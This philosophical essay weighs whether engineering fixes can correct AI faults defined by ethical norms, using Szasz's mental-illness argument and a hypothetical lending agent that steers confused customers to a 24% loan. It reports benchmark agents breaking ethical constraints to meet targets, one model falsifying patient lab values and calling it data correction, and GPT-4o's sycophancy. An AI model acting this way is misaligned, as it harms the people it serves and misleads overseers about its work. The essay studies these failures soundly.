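# Whether engineering fixes can address AI behaviour defined by ethical or social norms

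## Two kinds of fault and the tools used on both

Developers have a fairly small set of tools for changing an AI system's unwanted behaviour. They can edit the code around the system, rewrite its instructions, filter its output, or train it further. They use these tools on malfunctions, such as arithmetic errors, and also on flattery, unfair treatment and blackmail, where the system may run exactly as built and the complaint is that nobody ought to act that way. People disagree about whether the tools suit the second kind of fault. In 1960 the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz argued that medicine was the wrong remedy for conduct that violates only ethical norms, and one can make a parallel argument about engineering and AI.

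### A lender's agent

In a hypothetical case, a consumer lender runs an AI agent, a language model connected to software that lets it take actions. The agent looks up accounts, answers customers and fills in loan applications, and it has two faults.

The agent misreads dates that customers write day-first. When a customer gives their payday as 03/04, meaning 3 April, the agent records 4 March and schedules the first repayment a month too early.

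The agent also steers confused customers to more expensive loans. It tells customers who ask sharp questions about interest about a loan at 9% a year, but it tells those who seem lost mostly about one at 24%, even though they qualify for both. Nobody told the agent to do this. Everything it tells customers is true, and it meets all the lender's sales and accuracy targets.

The misread dates break a technical norm, which is a standard of correctness that comes from a specification (a checkable statement of what a system must do), a requirement or a measured target. Anyone with the customer's form and a calendar can show that the agent got the date wrong. The steering breaks an ethical or social norm, which is a standard that people or societies hold about how one ought to act and is open to dispute. Most people would say that a lender should not profit from a customer's confusion, but someone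 could reply that adults are responsible for reading the terms, and checking the form would not settle that disagreement.

The lender's own measurements will not reveal the steering. *TourMart* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI travel agents, describes the same problem on booking platforms. These platforms run A/B tests, showing different users different versions of a message and counting the bookings. A message that pushes a traveller towards a worse option with a higher commission looks the same in those counts as one that points the traveller to a better match.

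There is some evidence that models behave like this. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) replicates work by Wu and colleagues, who found that most leading models recommend a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price when their instructions mildly hint at sponsorship. In the replication, two older OpenAI models promoted a payday lender to a user in financial distress in 200 of 200 trials. But the researchers planted the hint in the flight experiments, and the lender's agent has had none.

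*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer parallel. In its 40 simulated workplace tasks, a performance target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety constraint. One version of each task states the target without ordering the agent to reach it. On that version, models deliberately broke the constraint in anywhere from 0% of runs (Claude Opus 4.7) to 56.4% (Grok 4.20). Li and colleagues caution that such rates do not estimate how often agents misbehave in real use. The results do suggest that a fault like the steering is realistic but not inevitable.

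Many faults break both kinds of norm. In one of the same tasks, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial. Only 30 qualify, and another 25 have a laboratory value of 10.5, above the cut-off of 10.0. The model Minimax-M2.7 overwrote those 25 records with invented lower values and described this as correcting the data. Its instructions were to recruit only patients who genuinely met the criteria, so it broke a technical norm. It also broke an ethical norm, because falsifying medical records would be wrong even without that instruction.

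Law and professional codes lie in between. They often turn a view about how one ought to treat people into text that a regulator can enforce. The lender's case is close to current practice. *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (Reuters, 2025) reported that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were preparing trials of AI agents with retail customers, and that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority planned to apply its existing rules to them. In *Banks*, a written answer to Parliament, Lord Livermore (2026) explained that the Consumer Duty, one of these rules, requires firms to act in good faith and avoid foreseeable harm, and that using AI does not absolve them. "Good faith" is an ethical term with legal force, and a regulator who applies it still has to judge conduct. If a lender also wrote the duty into its agent's requirements, the steering would break a technical norm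 as well.

In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority makes much the same distinction between the faults. It treats the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant" separately from the risk that even a faithful agent makes errors, and it considers steering that harms consumers' economic interests likely to be unlawful. For both risks, however, it advises businesses to train the system, monitor it, and refine it quickly when problems appear.

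### How developers make and change a language model

An engineering fix is a change to a system's code, data, training, instructions or filters that is meant to remove unwanted behaviour. Its effect depends on how the system came to behave that way, which differs between language models and ordinary software.

A language model takes in text and computes, piece by piece, what text is likely to come next. It does this with a very large network of simple units. Each connection between units has a strength, stored as a number called a weight, and the weights largely determine what the model does with a given input. Engineers don't write the weights by hand; the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, describes the model as learning from data, unlike conventional software, which relies on hand-written instructions.

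Most of this learning happens in pretraining. Developers run a huge amount of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a lot about language and the world. It may also have learned to read 03/04 as a day in March if American dates were common in the text.

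Developers then refine the base model. In fine-tuning on examples, they supply good responses and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make similar responses more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or program rates them, and the algorithm makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. For mathematics or code, the rating can come from a mechanical check. For most other tasks, it comes from human preferences or from a program trained to predict them. In the lender's case, a program can check whether a date is right, but someone has to judge whether a loan recommendation is fair, and that person may give a sales pitch a high rating.

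Other tools don't change the weights. Developers can place written instructions, known as a system prompt, ahead of every conversation. They can also add a filter, a separate program that inspects the model's inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. The lender could try any of these on either fault.

| Tool | What it alters | Use on the misread dates | Use on the steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing code | The software around the model | Convert all dates to one format before the model reads them | Display the cheapest available loan first |
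| Written instructions | The text ahead of each conversation | Tell the model to read dates day-first | Tell the model to recommend the cheapest suitable loan |
| Output filter | Which answers reach the customer | Hold back schedules whose dates do not match the form | Hold back the 24% offer if the customer qualifies for 9% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | The weights | Supply forms with the dates read correctly | Supply conversations in which confused customers get a patient explanation |
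| Reinforcement learning | The weights | Reward correct dates | Reward advice that raters judge fair |

Nothing in the mechanics separates the last two columns, which goes a long way towards explaining why developers reach for the same tools.

Retraining means further training that changes a model's weights, whether by examples or by reinforcement learning. It differs from editing a faulty line of code. If the lender had used a conventional program to read its forms, and one line assumed that the month comes first, a programmer could have found that line, reversed the order, and said in advance which inputs the program would now treat differently. In a model, the tendency to misread dates, like the tendency to steer, arises instead from a huge number of weights that also serve everything else the model does. The developer chooses the examples or the ratings, an algorithm adjusts the weights,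 and the developer learns from tests what has changed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specifications. Behaviour that the tests don't measure can change during this process.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Automated tests looked good and trial users liked the model, but some expert testers said that it felt slightly off.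 OpenAI launched it anyway. Two days after completing the release, the company rewrote the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

So engineering tools introduced the flattery and removed most of it within a week, although going back to an older model is easier than repairing a new one. Microsoft had less success with Tay, a chatbot it released in 2016, which Twitter users got to post racist messages in less than a day. Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, recounts that Microsoft released a patched version a week later, saw the same behaviour return, and withdrew Tay permanently. Tay is too old to be strong evidence about current methods. Still, people objected to both systems on ethical grounds and only one fix worked, so it would be hasty to conclude that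 a fix must fail just because the norm is an ethical one.

### Category mistakes

Critics who think engineering is the wrong sort of remedy for an ethical fault can call its use a category mistake, which means treating a thing as if it belonged to a logical type to which it does not belong. Gilbert Ryle explains the term with a story in *Descartes' Myth*, the opening chapter of his 1949 book *The Concept of Mind*. A visitor to Oxford or Cambridge sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, and then asks where the University is. The visitor has wrongly placed the University in the same category as its colleges, when it is the way all those parts fit together and not a further building.

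The visitor does not know how to use the word "university". Ryle was more interested in people who use a concept correctly in daily life but put it in the wrong category when they theorise. His example is a man who thinks of the Average Taxpayer as a fellow citizen, and so imagines an elusive person whom he never meets in the street. Ryle was mainly arguing against Descartes, whom he accused of treating the mind as a second, ghostly thing alongside the body.

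The charge against the lender's engineers would be that they record "misreads dates" and "steers confused customers" in the same defect log, and so treat a wrong as a malfunction. If that is a category mistake, better retraining would not help the lender, just as a longer tour would not help the visitor find the University. If it is not, the failures of retraining are ordinary ones that more work might reduce.

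The label "category mistake" does not settle which of these applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* credits Ryle with coining the term but finds no satisfactory definition and relies on examples. "The number two is blue" sounds odd in a way that a plain falsehood does not. "The engineers trained the unfairness out of the model" does not sound odd in that way, and people readily understand it. The engineers could still be making a category mistake, because talk of the Average Taxpayer also sounds fine until someone draws a silly conclusion from it. But the critic still has to show which conclusion about AI is silly. Bishop also applies Ryle's term to AI, but to argue that computing machinery cannot understand anything at all. One could accept that claim without thinking that technical and ethical norms need different remedies.

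### What "properly address" can mean

Whether an engineering fix can properly address behaviour that counts as a fault because it violates an ethical or social norm depends on what "properly address" means, and it can mean at least three things. An engineer who says retraining has fixed the steering and a critic who says retraining could never fix it may therefore both be right.

**Can a fix change the behaviour?** For the lender, the question is whether confused customers now get the same offers as everyone else, including in conversations unlike those its developers trained and tested on. Experiments can answer this, and sometimes a small intervention is enough. In *Just Ask for a Table*, a user's request of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) for a neutral comparison table cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0%, on average, across ten open-source models. However, the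 request did not change the models' weights, and a confused borrower is very unlikely to think of making it.

**Can a fix change the behaviour for the right reason?** After training, the agent might stop steering customers because it has something like a regard for their interests, or because it has picked up which phrases raters mark down. Its behaviour could look the same in either case for months, then differ when a customer shows confusion in an unfamiliar way. Hardly anyone would care why an agent reads dates correctly, so long as it also does so on new forms. But some people would care why it stopped steering, even if the fix carried over to new cases, because they think fair dealing depends partly on the reason for it. Recognising a wrong is evidently not enough to prevent it, since Li and colleagues found that models often judged their own runs unethical after carrying them out. People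 also dispute whether a model can act for reasons at all.

Fixing the agent does not always make up for the harm it caused. Customers who took the 24% loan have been overpaying. The lender may owe them money, an explanation and an apology, and someone there may have to answer for targets that rewarded the steering. Retraining the agent provides none of this. The misread dates can also leave the lender owing money, since a customer who paid a late fee because of the agent's error should get it back. In this respect the two faults differ less than their definitions suggest.

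## Szasz's argument about ethical norms and medical remedies

The mismatch argument holds that a remedy built for one kind of norm cannot correct departures from another kind. In *The Myth of Mental Illness* (1960), Thomas Szasz made a version of this argument about his own profession, psychiatry. He accepted that psychiatric patients had real troubles, but thought these were "problems in living", meaning conflicts over how to live and get along with other people. He argued that calling them illnesses led people to seek the wrong kind of help.

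### The argument in the 1960 paper

Szasz starts from the idea that any illness is a departure from a norm. For the body, the norm is structural and functional integrity. A broken leg departs from it, and a doctor can describe the break in anatomical terms without judging how the patient ought to live. Szasz grants that the desirability of bodily health is an ethical value, but he thinks we can define health in anatomical and physiological terms.

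He then asks what norm a mentally ill person departs from. He finds this hard to answer, but is certain that any answer will need psychosocial, ethical or legal concepts. A psychiatrist who diagnoses "excessive repression" relies on a psychological idea of how much repression is normal. One who takes chronic hostility, vengefulness or divorce as a sign of mental illness relies on the ethical norm that people ought to be loving and kind and stay married. Many psychiatrists of the time believed that only a mentally ill person would commit homicide, and Szasz objects that this turns a legal concept into a standard of mental health.

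Psychiatrists measure the problem by these norms but look to medicine for the remedy. Szasz argues that medical action is meant to correct only medical deviations, so it "seems logically absurd" to expect it to solve problems defined on non-medical grounds. He suggests applying this point to tranquillisers and to any other drug that doctors give for problems in living.

The argument has three premises:

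1. **Norm premise:** what people call mental illness is a fault only by a psychosocial, ethical or legal norm.
2. **Remedy premise:** medical treatment is for correcting departures from medical norms only.
3. **Transfer premise:** a remedy designed for one kind of norm cannot correct departures from another.

If all three premises are true, medical treatment cannot correct what people call mental illness. Szasz more or less states the norm premise and the remedy premise. He never states the transfer premise, but his argument depends on it. Without it, a treatment for bodily disease might still help with hostility, and hoping for that would be optimistic but not absurd.

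Szasz exempts true brain disease from his argument. He accepts that people who think and act strangely because of syphilis of the brain or intoxication are ill, though he would say that the brain is ill and not the mind. He objects to what he describes as many of his colleagues' assumption that researchers will eventually find a subtle neurological defect behind every disorder of thinking and behaviour. He thinks damage to the nervous system can explain a gap in someone's field of vision but not a belief, whether in Christianity, in Communism, or in the idea that one's own organs are rotting.

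He adds that a man's statement that he is Napoleon counts as a mental symptom only if the listener believes that he is not Napoleon. The listener compares the man's ideas with their own and with those of their society, and Szasz concludes that the notion of a mental symptom is tied to its social and ethical context. This example seems weaker than hostility or divorce, because deciding whether the man is Napoleon is a judgement of fact, as is deciding what an X-ray shows. Two people can agree on all the facts of a divorce and still disagree about whether anything is wrong.

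### Whether mental disorders also break a natural norm

The norm premise depends heavily on the word "only". Szasz could be right that psychiatrists apply social and ethical standards but mistaken that nothing else is wrong with their patients.

Christopher Boorse (1975), in *On the Distinction between Disease and Illness*, agrees with Szasz that bodily medicine should set the meaning of "health", and works out the bodily norm in more detail. On his account, the function of a part of an organism is its standard contribution to goals that the organism actually pursues, above all survival and reproduction. The heart's function, for example, is to supply the body with blood. A disease is a condition that interferes with functions typical of the species. Boorse considers disease a value-free concept because biologists can identify diseases in fruit flies or sharks without thinking that the animals'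 health is good for anyone.

He compares health to the mechanical condition of a 1965 Volkswagen. The car is in perfect condition when it matches the designer's specifications, whether or not the design was good. Fitting a high-performance carburettor may make it a better car, but does not put it in better condition. Biologists have to work out an organism's "design" by studying its species.

Boorse uses "illness" more narrowly, and his criteria for it do involve values. An illness is a disease serious enough to incapacitate. It is also bad for the person who has it, entitles them to special treatment, and excuses conduct that others would normally criticise.

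If minds have standard functions as hearts do, a mental condition can violate natural norms as well as social ones. Perhaps the function of perception is to give people information about their surroundings, and hallucinations interfere with this. The norm premise would then be false of hallucinations, even if society also disapproved of them.

However, Boorse's 1975 paper does not show this, and it gives Szasz's opponents little help on hostility and divorce. Boorse assumes for the sake of discussion that there are natural mental functions and that the recognised disorders interfere with them. Even on that assumption, he would probably restrict "mental illness" to psychoses and disabling neuroses, and he doubts that mental illness will ever be "just like any other illness". He also sees no reason to think that whatever society disapproves of is unhealthy.

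Jerome Wakefield's "harmful dysfunction" account defines mental disorder using both kinds of norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Disorder (Illness)* (2019), the account counts a condition as a mental disorder only if it harms the person by the standards of their culture and results from an internal mechanism failing to perform its natural function. A mechanism's natural function is an effect that helps explain, in evolutionary terms, why the mechanism exists. Someone grieving for a parent may suffer badly but has no disorder if every mechanism is working as it evolved to. If Wakefield is right, Szasz recognised that the definition depends on cultural norms but missed that it also requires a failure of natural function.

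According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics argue that Boorse reintroduces values when he chooses which group to compare a person with, or decides how far below average counts as dysfunction. Critics of Wakefield say he relies on unsupported assumptions about how natural selection shaped the mind, and that preferring evolutionary fitness is itself a value judgement. Boorse and Wakefield also disagree about whether a disease must be harmful. Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield's harm-based critique*, argues that it need not be, since emphysema, type 1 diabetes and coronary atherosclerosis all have early stages without noticeable symptoms, and some skin disorders are harmless.

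The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no blood test or scan can yet independently verify a mental disorder. The broken mechanism is therefore usually a hypothesis. That is a reason to be wary of assuming that any given diagnosis identifies a broken mechanism, but little reason to think that none does. The norm premise looks right for divorce and vengefulness, but doubtful for psychosis.

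### Whether bodily illness is any different

Other critics agree with Szasz that mental illness is value-laden but deny that physical illness is different. *Is illness value laden* attributes this view to K. W. M. Fulford, a philosopher and psychiatrist. Fulford thinks that both are value terms, but that people overlook this in the physical case, where the values are less obvious. One plausible reason is that nearly everybody agrees that a heart attack is bad.

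The same summary describes Boorse as defending psychiatry on the ground that mental illness is value-free. His 1975 position was slightly different, since he called disease value-free but said that a negative evaluation is built into the term "ill".

If Fulford is right, a broken leg is also a fault by a value-laden standard. Szasz's argument would then imply that medicine cannot fix broken legs, but surgeons do mend them. The fact that a problem is defined by values would therefore not be enough to show that medicine cannot treat it.

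The psychiatrist Joanna Moncrieff (2017), in *Philosophy part 5: why disease and illness are concepts of the body*, argues against Peter Sedgwick's view that disvalue is central to the concept of disease. She objects that any unwanted situation could then be a disease. Boorse similarly points out that being moderately ugly or lacking Liszt's dexterity is undesirable, but neither is a disease.

These examples count against the view that being unwanted is *enough* to make something a disease. Someone could still say that disease requires both a bodily abnormality and a judgement that the abnormality is bad. Boorse also has counterexamples to that view, such as flat feet, which a man facing conscription may be glad to have. But it is unclear how much this point helps Szasz. Even if bodily disease is entirely value-free, medicine may still be able to help with problems that are not bodily diseases.

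Robert Kendell, a psychiatrist at the University of Edinburgh, wanted to abandon the distinction between mental and physical illness. He argued that people fall ill, rather than minds or bodies, and that illness usually involves both. Pain, a typical feature of bodily illness, is a psychological phenomenon. Family and twin studies show a genetic contribution to depression, a typical mental illness, and researchers can bring on a depressed mood in people prone to it by changing the amount of tryptophan, an amino acid, in their diet. He added that the standard classifications often follow the division of labour between specialists. For example, the tenth edition of the World Health Organization's list puts vascular dementia under mental disorders, although its cause lies in the blood vessels. In *Mental and physical illness*, a reply to letters about his argument, Kendell (2001) explained that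 he thought both terms misleading, so he was not proposing to call mental illness physical.

This is good evidence against a sharp line between illnesses of the mind and illnesses of the body. It is weaker evidence against the norm premise, because Szasz contrasts two kinds of norm. Genes and diet presumably affect how hostile people are, but that alone wouldn't show that every hostile person has a malfunctioning brain. To show that a biological difference is a fault, Kendell needs an account of proper function, such as Boorse's or Wakefield's. His evidence does count against Szasz on whether medical means can affect a condition that doctors recognise mainly by mood and conduct.

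### What medicine is for

The remedy premise is false as a description of what doctors do. Boorse points out that they regularly correct conditions that are not diseases, such as adolescent fertility, unwanted pregnancy, and noses and breasts that people are unhappy with. Contraception even deliberately interferes with a healthy function.

Szasz lists birth control and abortion among the places where medicine meets ethics, and he says that medical practice is "intimately tied to ethics". He adds only that psychiatry's tie to ethics is much closer, and doesn't discuss the matter further. But these cases matter to his argument because they show doctors using medical skills for ends unrelated to restoring the body to its norm.

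Szasz could make the premise true by using "medical action" to mean only the treatment of disease. A doctor who prescribes contraceptives or gives a tranquilliser to a hostile man would then not be performing a medical action. But the premise would no longer imply anything about what the tranquilliser will do.

The premise also fits some psychiatric remedies badly. Szasz describes the whole therapeutic framework as covertly medical, yet he also writes that much of psychotherapy may consist of clarifying and weighing a patient's goals and values, and working out how to harmonise, realise or give them up. That sounds like the kind of help a person with a problem in living needs. His argument therefore applies much more to drugs and other physical treatments than to conversation.

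Some philosophers have taken a view like Szasz's about particular diagnoses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Louis Charland, who holds that borderline, narcissistic and antisocial personality disorders respond better to persuasion and to something like the "moral treatment" of early asylums, which relied more on a kind and orderly regime than on medicines. Someone could hold this view of personality disorders but not of schizophrenia.

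### Whether medical means can solve a non-medical problem

Suppose a couple do not want another child. Their problem comes from their plans, their income or their beliefs, and no doctor could discover it by examining them. A contraceptive pill can still solve it, because pregnancy depends on a bodily process that a drug can interrupt whatever the couple's reasons for not wanting a child.

Szasz might reply that pregnancy, unlike hostility or divorce, is a bodily event. But the cases he exempts from his argument are also a problem for the transfer premise. *The myth of mental illness: 50 years later* (Szasz, 2011) describes how doctors traced one form of "madness" after another to a bodily disease, such as beriberi or neurosyphilis.

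Suppose an asylum doctor who knows nothing about beriberi, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin B1, happens to give the vitamin to a patient with the disease. The patient might well improve, even though people had judged him mad entirely by psychosocial standards, based on how he talked and behaved. Szasz would say, correctly, that the patient had a bodily disease all along, but the doctor could not have known this from the way people had defined the problem. Whether a drug will change someone's behaviour depends on what causes the behaviour, and the norm it violates does not reveal the cause.

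Depression raises the same issue, though its underlying cause is not settled. Psychiatrists diagnose it from symptoms, with no biological test. Kendell argued that some drugs relieve depression in people who are ill but don't affect the mood of people who are not. Researchers still dispute how much antidepressants help, and for whom, but they have to settle this with trials rather than by analysing the word "depression".

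Still, part of the transfer premise seems right. Near the end of the 1960 paper, Szasz warns against solving substitute problems. His example is a person who battles stomach acid and chronic fatigue instead of facing up to a marital conflict. An antacid may treat the acid well but leave the marriage as unhappy as before.

A sedative for a hostile man is a harder case, because it may actually make him less hostile. Whether that solves the problem depends on why he is hostile. If his anger is a side effect of another medicine, calming him until it wears off may be all he needs. If he is angry because his brother cheated him out of an inheritance, the sedative does not settle the dispute. A psychiatrist who records only how hostile the man is will report success in both cases. So a medical remedy can change the behaviour people object to without resolving the conflict behind it. One has to examine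 the particular case to find out whether this has happened, and Szasz's argument was supposed to make that unnecessary.

### Szasz's restatement in 2010

In the 2010 address, Szasz relies more openly on the pathologist's definition of disease as a structural or functional alteration of cells, tissues and organs. By this definition, a mind can be ill only metaphorically, as an economy can be sick. He calls this an "analytic truth", meaning that it is true by definition and no evidence could refute it. If a patient with a psychiatric diagnosis turns out to have a brain tumour, Szasz takes this to confirm his view, since the doctor mistook a bodily illness for a mental one.

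Szasz also argues that bodily diseases have causes, whereas people called mentally ill have reasons for what they do, and that drugs cannot treat or cure those reasons. In 1960 he had written that it "seems" absurd to expect medical help with such problems. Fifty years later he made the claim without that qualification.

In the address, Szasz recalls the 1960 essay and the book that followed it as an attack on involuntary treatment, but the essay barely discusses coercion. He also quotes the historian Roy Porter, who summed up Szasz's thesis by calling the search for the origins of mental illness "a category mistake or sheer bad faith". The 1960 essay does not use Ryle's term "category mistake", although its argument is close to that idea.

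The definition cannot support the claim about drugs. If a trial showed that a drug stops patients from hearing voices, Szasz could say that these patients must have had an undetected brain disease, but then his view allows drugs for anyone they help. He could instead say that the drug stopped the voices without "treating" anything, because there was no disease to treat. That may be consistent, but patients who wanted the voices to stop would still have got what they wanted. Neither reply gives a doctor a reason to expect the drug to fail.

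In *Mental illness no metaphor: five uneasy pieces*, published in Psychiatric Times, the psychiatrist Ronald Pies attacks the claim that mental illness is a metaphor. He points out that New York Times reporters were using ordinary English, not speaking figuratively, when they wrote about the "severe mental illness" of the man accused of a mass shooting in Aurora, Colorado. The reporters do seem to have meant the phrase literally, but that does not show that they were right. People once spoke literally of witches, and Szasz had already compared belief in mental illness to belief in witchcraft.

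Hanna Pickard defends part of Szasz's view without relying on a definition of illness. In *Mental illness is indeed a myth*, she uses a type of thought experiment that philosophers developed for natural kinds, which are groupings such as gold whose members share an underlying nature. In a typical example, one asks whether a metal that looked just like gold but had a different atomic structure would be gold. Pickard's approach allows her to accept that mental illness involves problems in living, some of which may be moral. She thinks schizophrenia and the personality disorders are unlikely to be scientifically valid categories. Others disagree about schizophrenia, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the most plausible candidate for a natural kind among mental disorders.

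Pickard adds that science can still explain the symptoms. If researchers can explain why someone hears voices, they may find something that a drug could change, whether or not everyone diagnosed with schizophrenia has the same condition. A person can therefore agree with Szasz that mental illness is a myth and still expect some medical treatments to work.

### The strong and weak readings

Szasz's 1960 paper supports two readings of his argument. On the strong reading, he claims that medical remedies cannot solve problems defined by ethical or social norms. On the weak reading, he warns that a medical label can hide a value judgement, so that doctors and patients take a side in a moral dispute without noticing. The "logically absurd" passage makes the strong claim. But when Szasz describes his aims, he says he wants to counter a tendency to deny the moral aspects of psychiatry. In his conclusion,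 he limits his argument to the proposition that mental illness is a myth that disguises moral conflicts, and says he did not try to cover the whole of psychiatry.

The strong claim fails if the transfer premise is false, and contraception and beriberi are good reasons to think it is. The weak claim does not need that premise, only a modest version of the norm premise, which is that some diagnoses rest partly on ethical or social judgements. There is good evidence for this. Psychiatrists used to classify homosexuality as a disorder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this as an example of homophobia in diagnosis, and masochistic personality disorder as an example of treating misogynist gender roles as pathology. Boorse, who believes in a value-free science of health, also insists that psychiatry cannot replace moral debate.

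The weak claim gives doctors no general reason to stop treating people. Someone who is too depressed to eat or sleep usually wants relief, and hardly anyone would dispute that their condition is bad. The fact that this is a value judgement matters very little in such a case. It matters more when people dispute the judgement, or when someone other than the patient has hired the psychiatrist, which is why Szasz asks whose agent the psychiatrist is.

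If psychiatrists regarded the wish to divorce as a symptom, they might prescribe a pill that makes unhappily married people content to stay married. If the pill always worked, the strong claim would be wrong, because a drug would have removed something that was a fault only by an ethical norm. The weak claim would matter even more, because some patients would stay in marriages they had good reason to leave, and researchers who measured only the wish to divorce would count them as cured.

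## The argument applied to AI, and what counts as a bug

With engineering in the place of medicine, Szasz's argument becomes an argument about AI. Nobody seems to have published it in full, so this version is a reconstruction. It concerns the lender's agent, which steers confused customers to a loan at 24% when they qualify for one at 9%:

1. **Norm premise:** the steering is a fault only by an ethical or social norm.
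2. **Remedy premise:** engineering fixes are for correcting departures from technical norms only.
3. **Transfer premise:** a remedy designed for one kind of norm cannot correct departures from another.

If all three premises are true, the lender's engineers cannot correct the agent's steering by rewriting its instructions, filtering its answers or retraining it, even though these methods fix its misreading of dates.

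The norm premise holds in this example, at least until the lender adds a fairness requirement, because the agent says nothing false and meets all its targets. Szasz's argument needed the same transfer premise, and contraception counts against it here too. Only the remedy premise is new, and whether it is true depends on what engineers are doing when they debug.

The closest published use of Szasz is in Ashrafian's *Can Artificial Intelligences Suffer from Mental Illness?* (2016). Ashrafian imagines military robots that become unable to fight. Engineers find no physical fault in them, but a diagnostic system made for humans indicates depression, post-traumatic stress and psychosis. On Szasz's view, Ashrafian writes, these robots are not ill, because nothing material is wrong with them and they seem to have chosen their behaviour. Ashrafian also considers recoding the robots to remove their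 symptoms, but worries that this could violate the rights of a conscious machine. This worry is that recoding would change a robot's mind too much, whereas the mismatch argument claims that recoding would fail.

### How an AI system differs from a patient

An AI system's designers had purposes for it, so the lender's engineers can ask the managers what the agent is for. Nobody can do that for one of Boorse's organisms. Asking helps with the dates but much less with the steering, because the managers may never have thought about confused customers, or may be happy with the extra interest.

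Developers can also rerun training, whereas a psychiatrist who suspects that a harsh childhood made a patient hostile cannot bring him up again more kindly and compare the results. If developers suspect that some sales transcripts taught the agent to steer, they can go back to an earlier saved version, retrain it without those transcripts, and put the original and retrained agents through the same thousand conversations. Such experiments cost money and their results can be misleading, but they let developers start looking for a cause without waiting for the eventual discovery that Szasz's colleagues counted on.

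The remaining difference is that a set of weights has no natural condition, like a body's health, to supply the norm. The agent's reading of 03/04 is wrong only because its customers write the day first, and the error matters only because the lender wants repayments to follow payday. So both of the agent's faults are faults by standards that people set. The two kinds of norm still differ, since people can settle an argument about the date by checking a form and a calendar, but the two differ less than the norms for a broken leg and a divorce do.

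### What debugging is for

Engineers debug a program when it fails to do what someone required of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes computing systems as a series of levels. The top level is an intention, such as the lender's wish to collect the first repayment just after payday. The next is a specification, which turns the intention into requirements, such as reading the dates on the form day-first. The lower levels are an algorithm, source code, machine instructions, and the running hardware. The system is correct when each level implements the one above it.

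The entry quotes the philosopher Turner, for whom a specification has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". If the lender's software does not match its specification, an engineer corrects the software, but if a diagram describing the software does not match it, the engineer corrects the diagram.

Verification means checking a system against its specification. Engineers can try to prove mathematically that a program will always comply, or they can test it on a sample of inputs. Proofs become impractical for large programs that interact with users, so engineers rely heavily on testing. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out that testing can reveal bugs but never prove that there are none, because nobody can try every input. When a test does reveal a departure from the specification, engineers trace its cause, change the system and test again.

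The remedy premise looks right so far, since debugging makes software match a specification, and a specification sets a technical norm. But the specification must itself match what clients and users intended. If it doesn't, developers revise it and then change the software to match. Alan Turing recognised this sort of error in 1950, when he distinguished machines that fail to carry out their instructions from machines that carry them out correctly but still don't do what people wanted.

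In 2013 Fresco and Primiero, in *Miscomputation*, extended Turing's distinction into a classification of the ways a computation can go wrong. They argued that malfunction, as philosophers usually understand it, is only one of them. The main kinds look like this in the lender's software:

| Kind of error | What has gone wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The requirements are inconsistent | One rule says to use the payday on the form, another says to ignore it |
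| Failure | One level does not deliver what a higher level asks for | The specification says day-first, but the algorithm reads the month first |
| Slip | The programmer breaks a rule of the programming language | The code uses a date before anything has stored one |
| Operational malfunction | The hardware breaks down | An overheated chip corrupts the stored date |

The steering involves no contradictory rules, coding slips or broken hardware. It could still be a failure, because a specification can leave out something people wanted. If the lender's managers meant the agent to treat customers fairly but forgot to specify this, the steering is a failure in the ordinary engineering sense, and correcting it is routine engineering work. If they never cared about fairness, none of the four labels fits easily. The complaint then comes from customers or regulators, and the remedy premise is most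 plausible in this case.

Engineers often cannot tell in advance which complaints their specification covers. In *Miscomputation in software*, Petricek (2017) imagines students arguing about a real incident from January 2016, when Google Translate began to render "Russia" in Ukrainian text as "Mordor" and the name of Russia's foreign minister as "sad little horse". The program had learned these translations from the way some Ukrainians wrote after Russia annexed Crimea. One student says this was not an error, because the program followed its learning algorithm. Another replies that the real specification must have been to translate well and accurately, which the first dismisses as a marketing slogan. A third finds it strange that the class seems unable to classify the error without knowing whether Google fixed it by cleaning the data or by changing the algorithm.

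The students also notice that nobody knew an accurate translation had to exclude "Mordor" until the program produced it. Similarly, the lender's managers might sincerely say they had always wanted fair treatment, although none of them had thought about confused customers until a journalist called.

### Whether software can malfunction

Philosophers disagree about whether software can malfunction, and their disagreement affects what an engineer can be said to repair. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) starts from two ways a manufactured object can go wrong. It *dysfunctions* if it does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect of objects of its type, like an old windscreen wiper that leaves streaks. It *misfunctions* if it does its job but also has an avoidable harmful side effect. The paper's example is a film camera that takes good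 pictures but overheats and may burn the photographer.

Floridi and colleagues treat "without burning the photographer" as a constraint on how a camera should do its job, not as part of the job, so the overheating camera still performs its function. They argue against defining that function as taking pictures without hurting anyone, because the list of things a camera must not do has no end. It must also not interfere with other appliances, give off smoke, smell foul and so on.

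This distinction fits the lender's agent well. Its job is to answer questions and fill in applications, and it does both. "Without exploiting confused customers" is a constraint on how it does that job. For Floridi and colleagues, a type of product misfunctions if its normal use typically has a side effect that gives one a reason not to use it, and a comparable product could do the same job without that side effect. The steering probably meets the last condition, since some of the models Li and colleagues tested almost never misbehaved this way.

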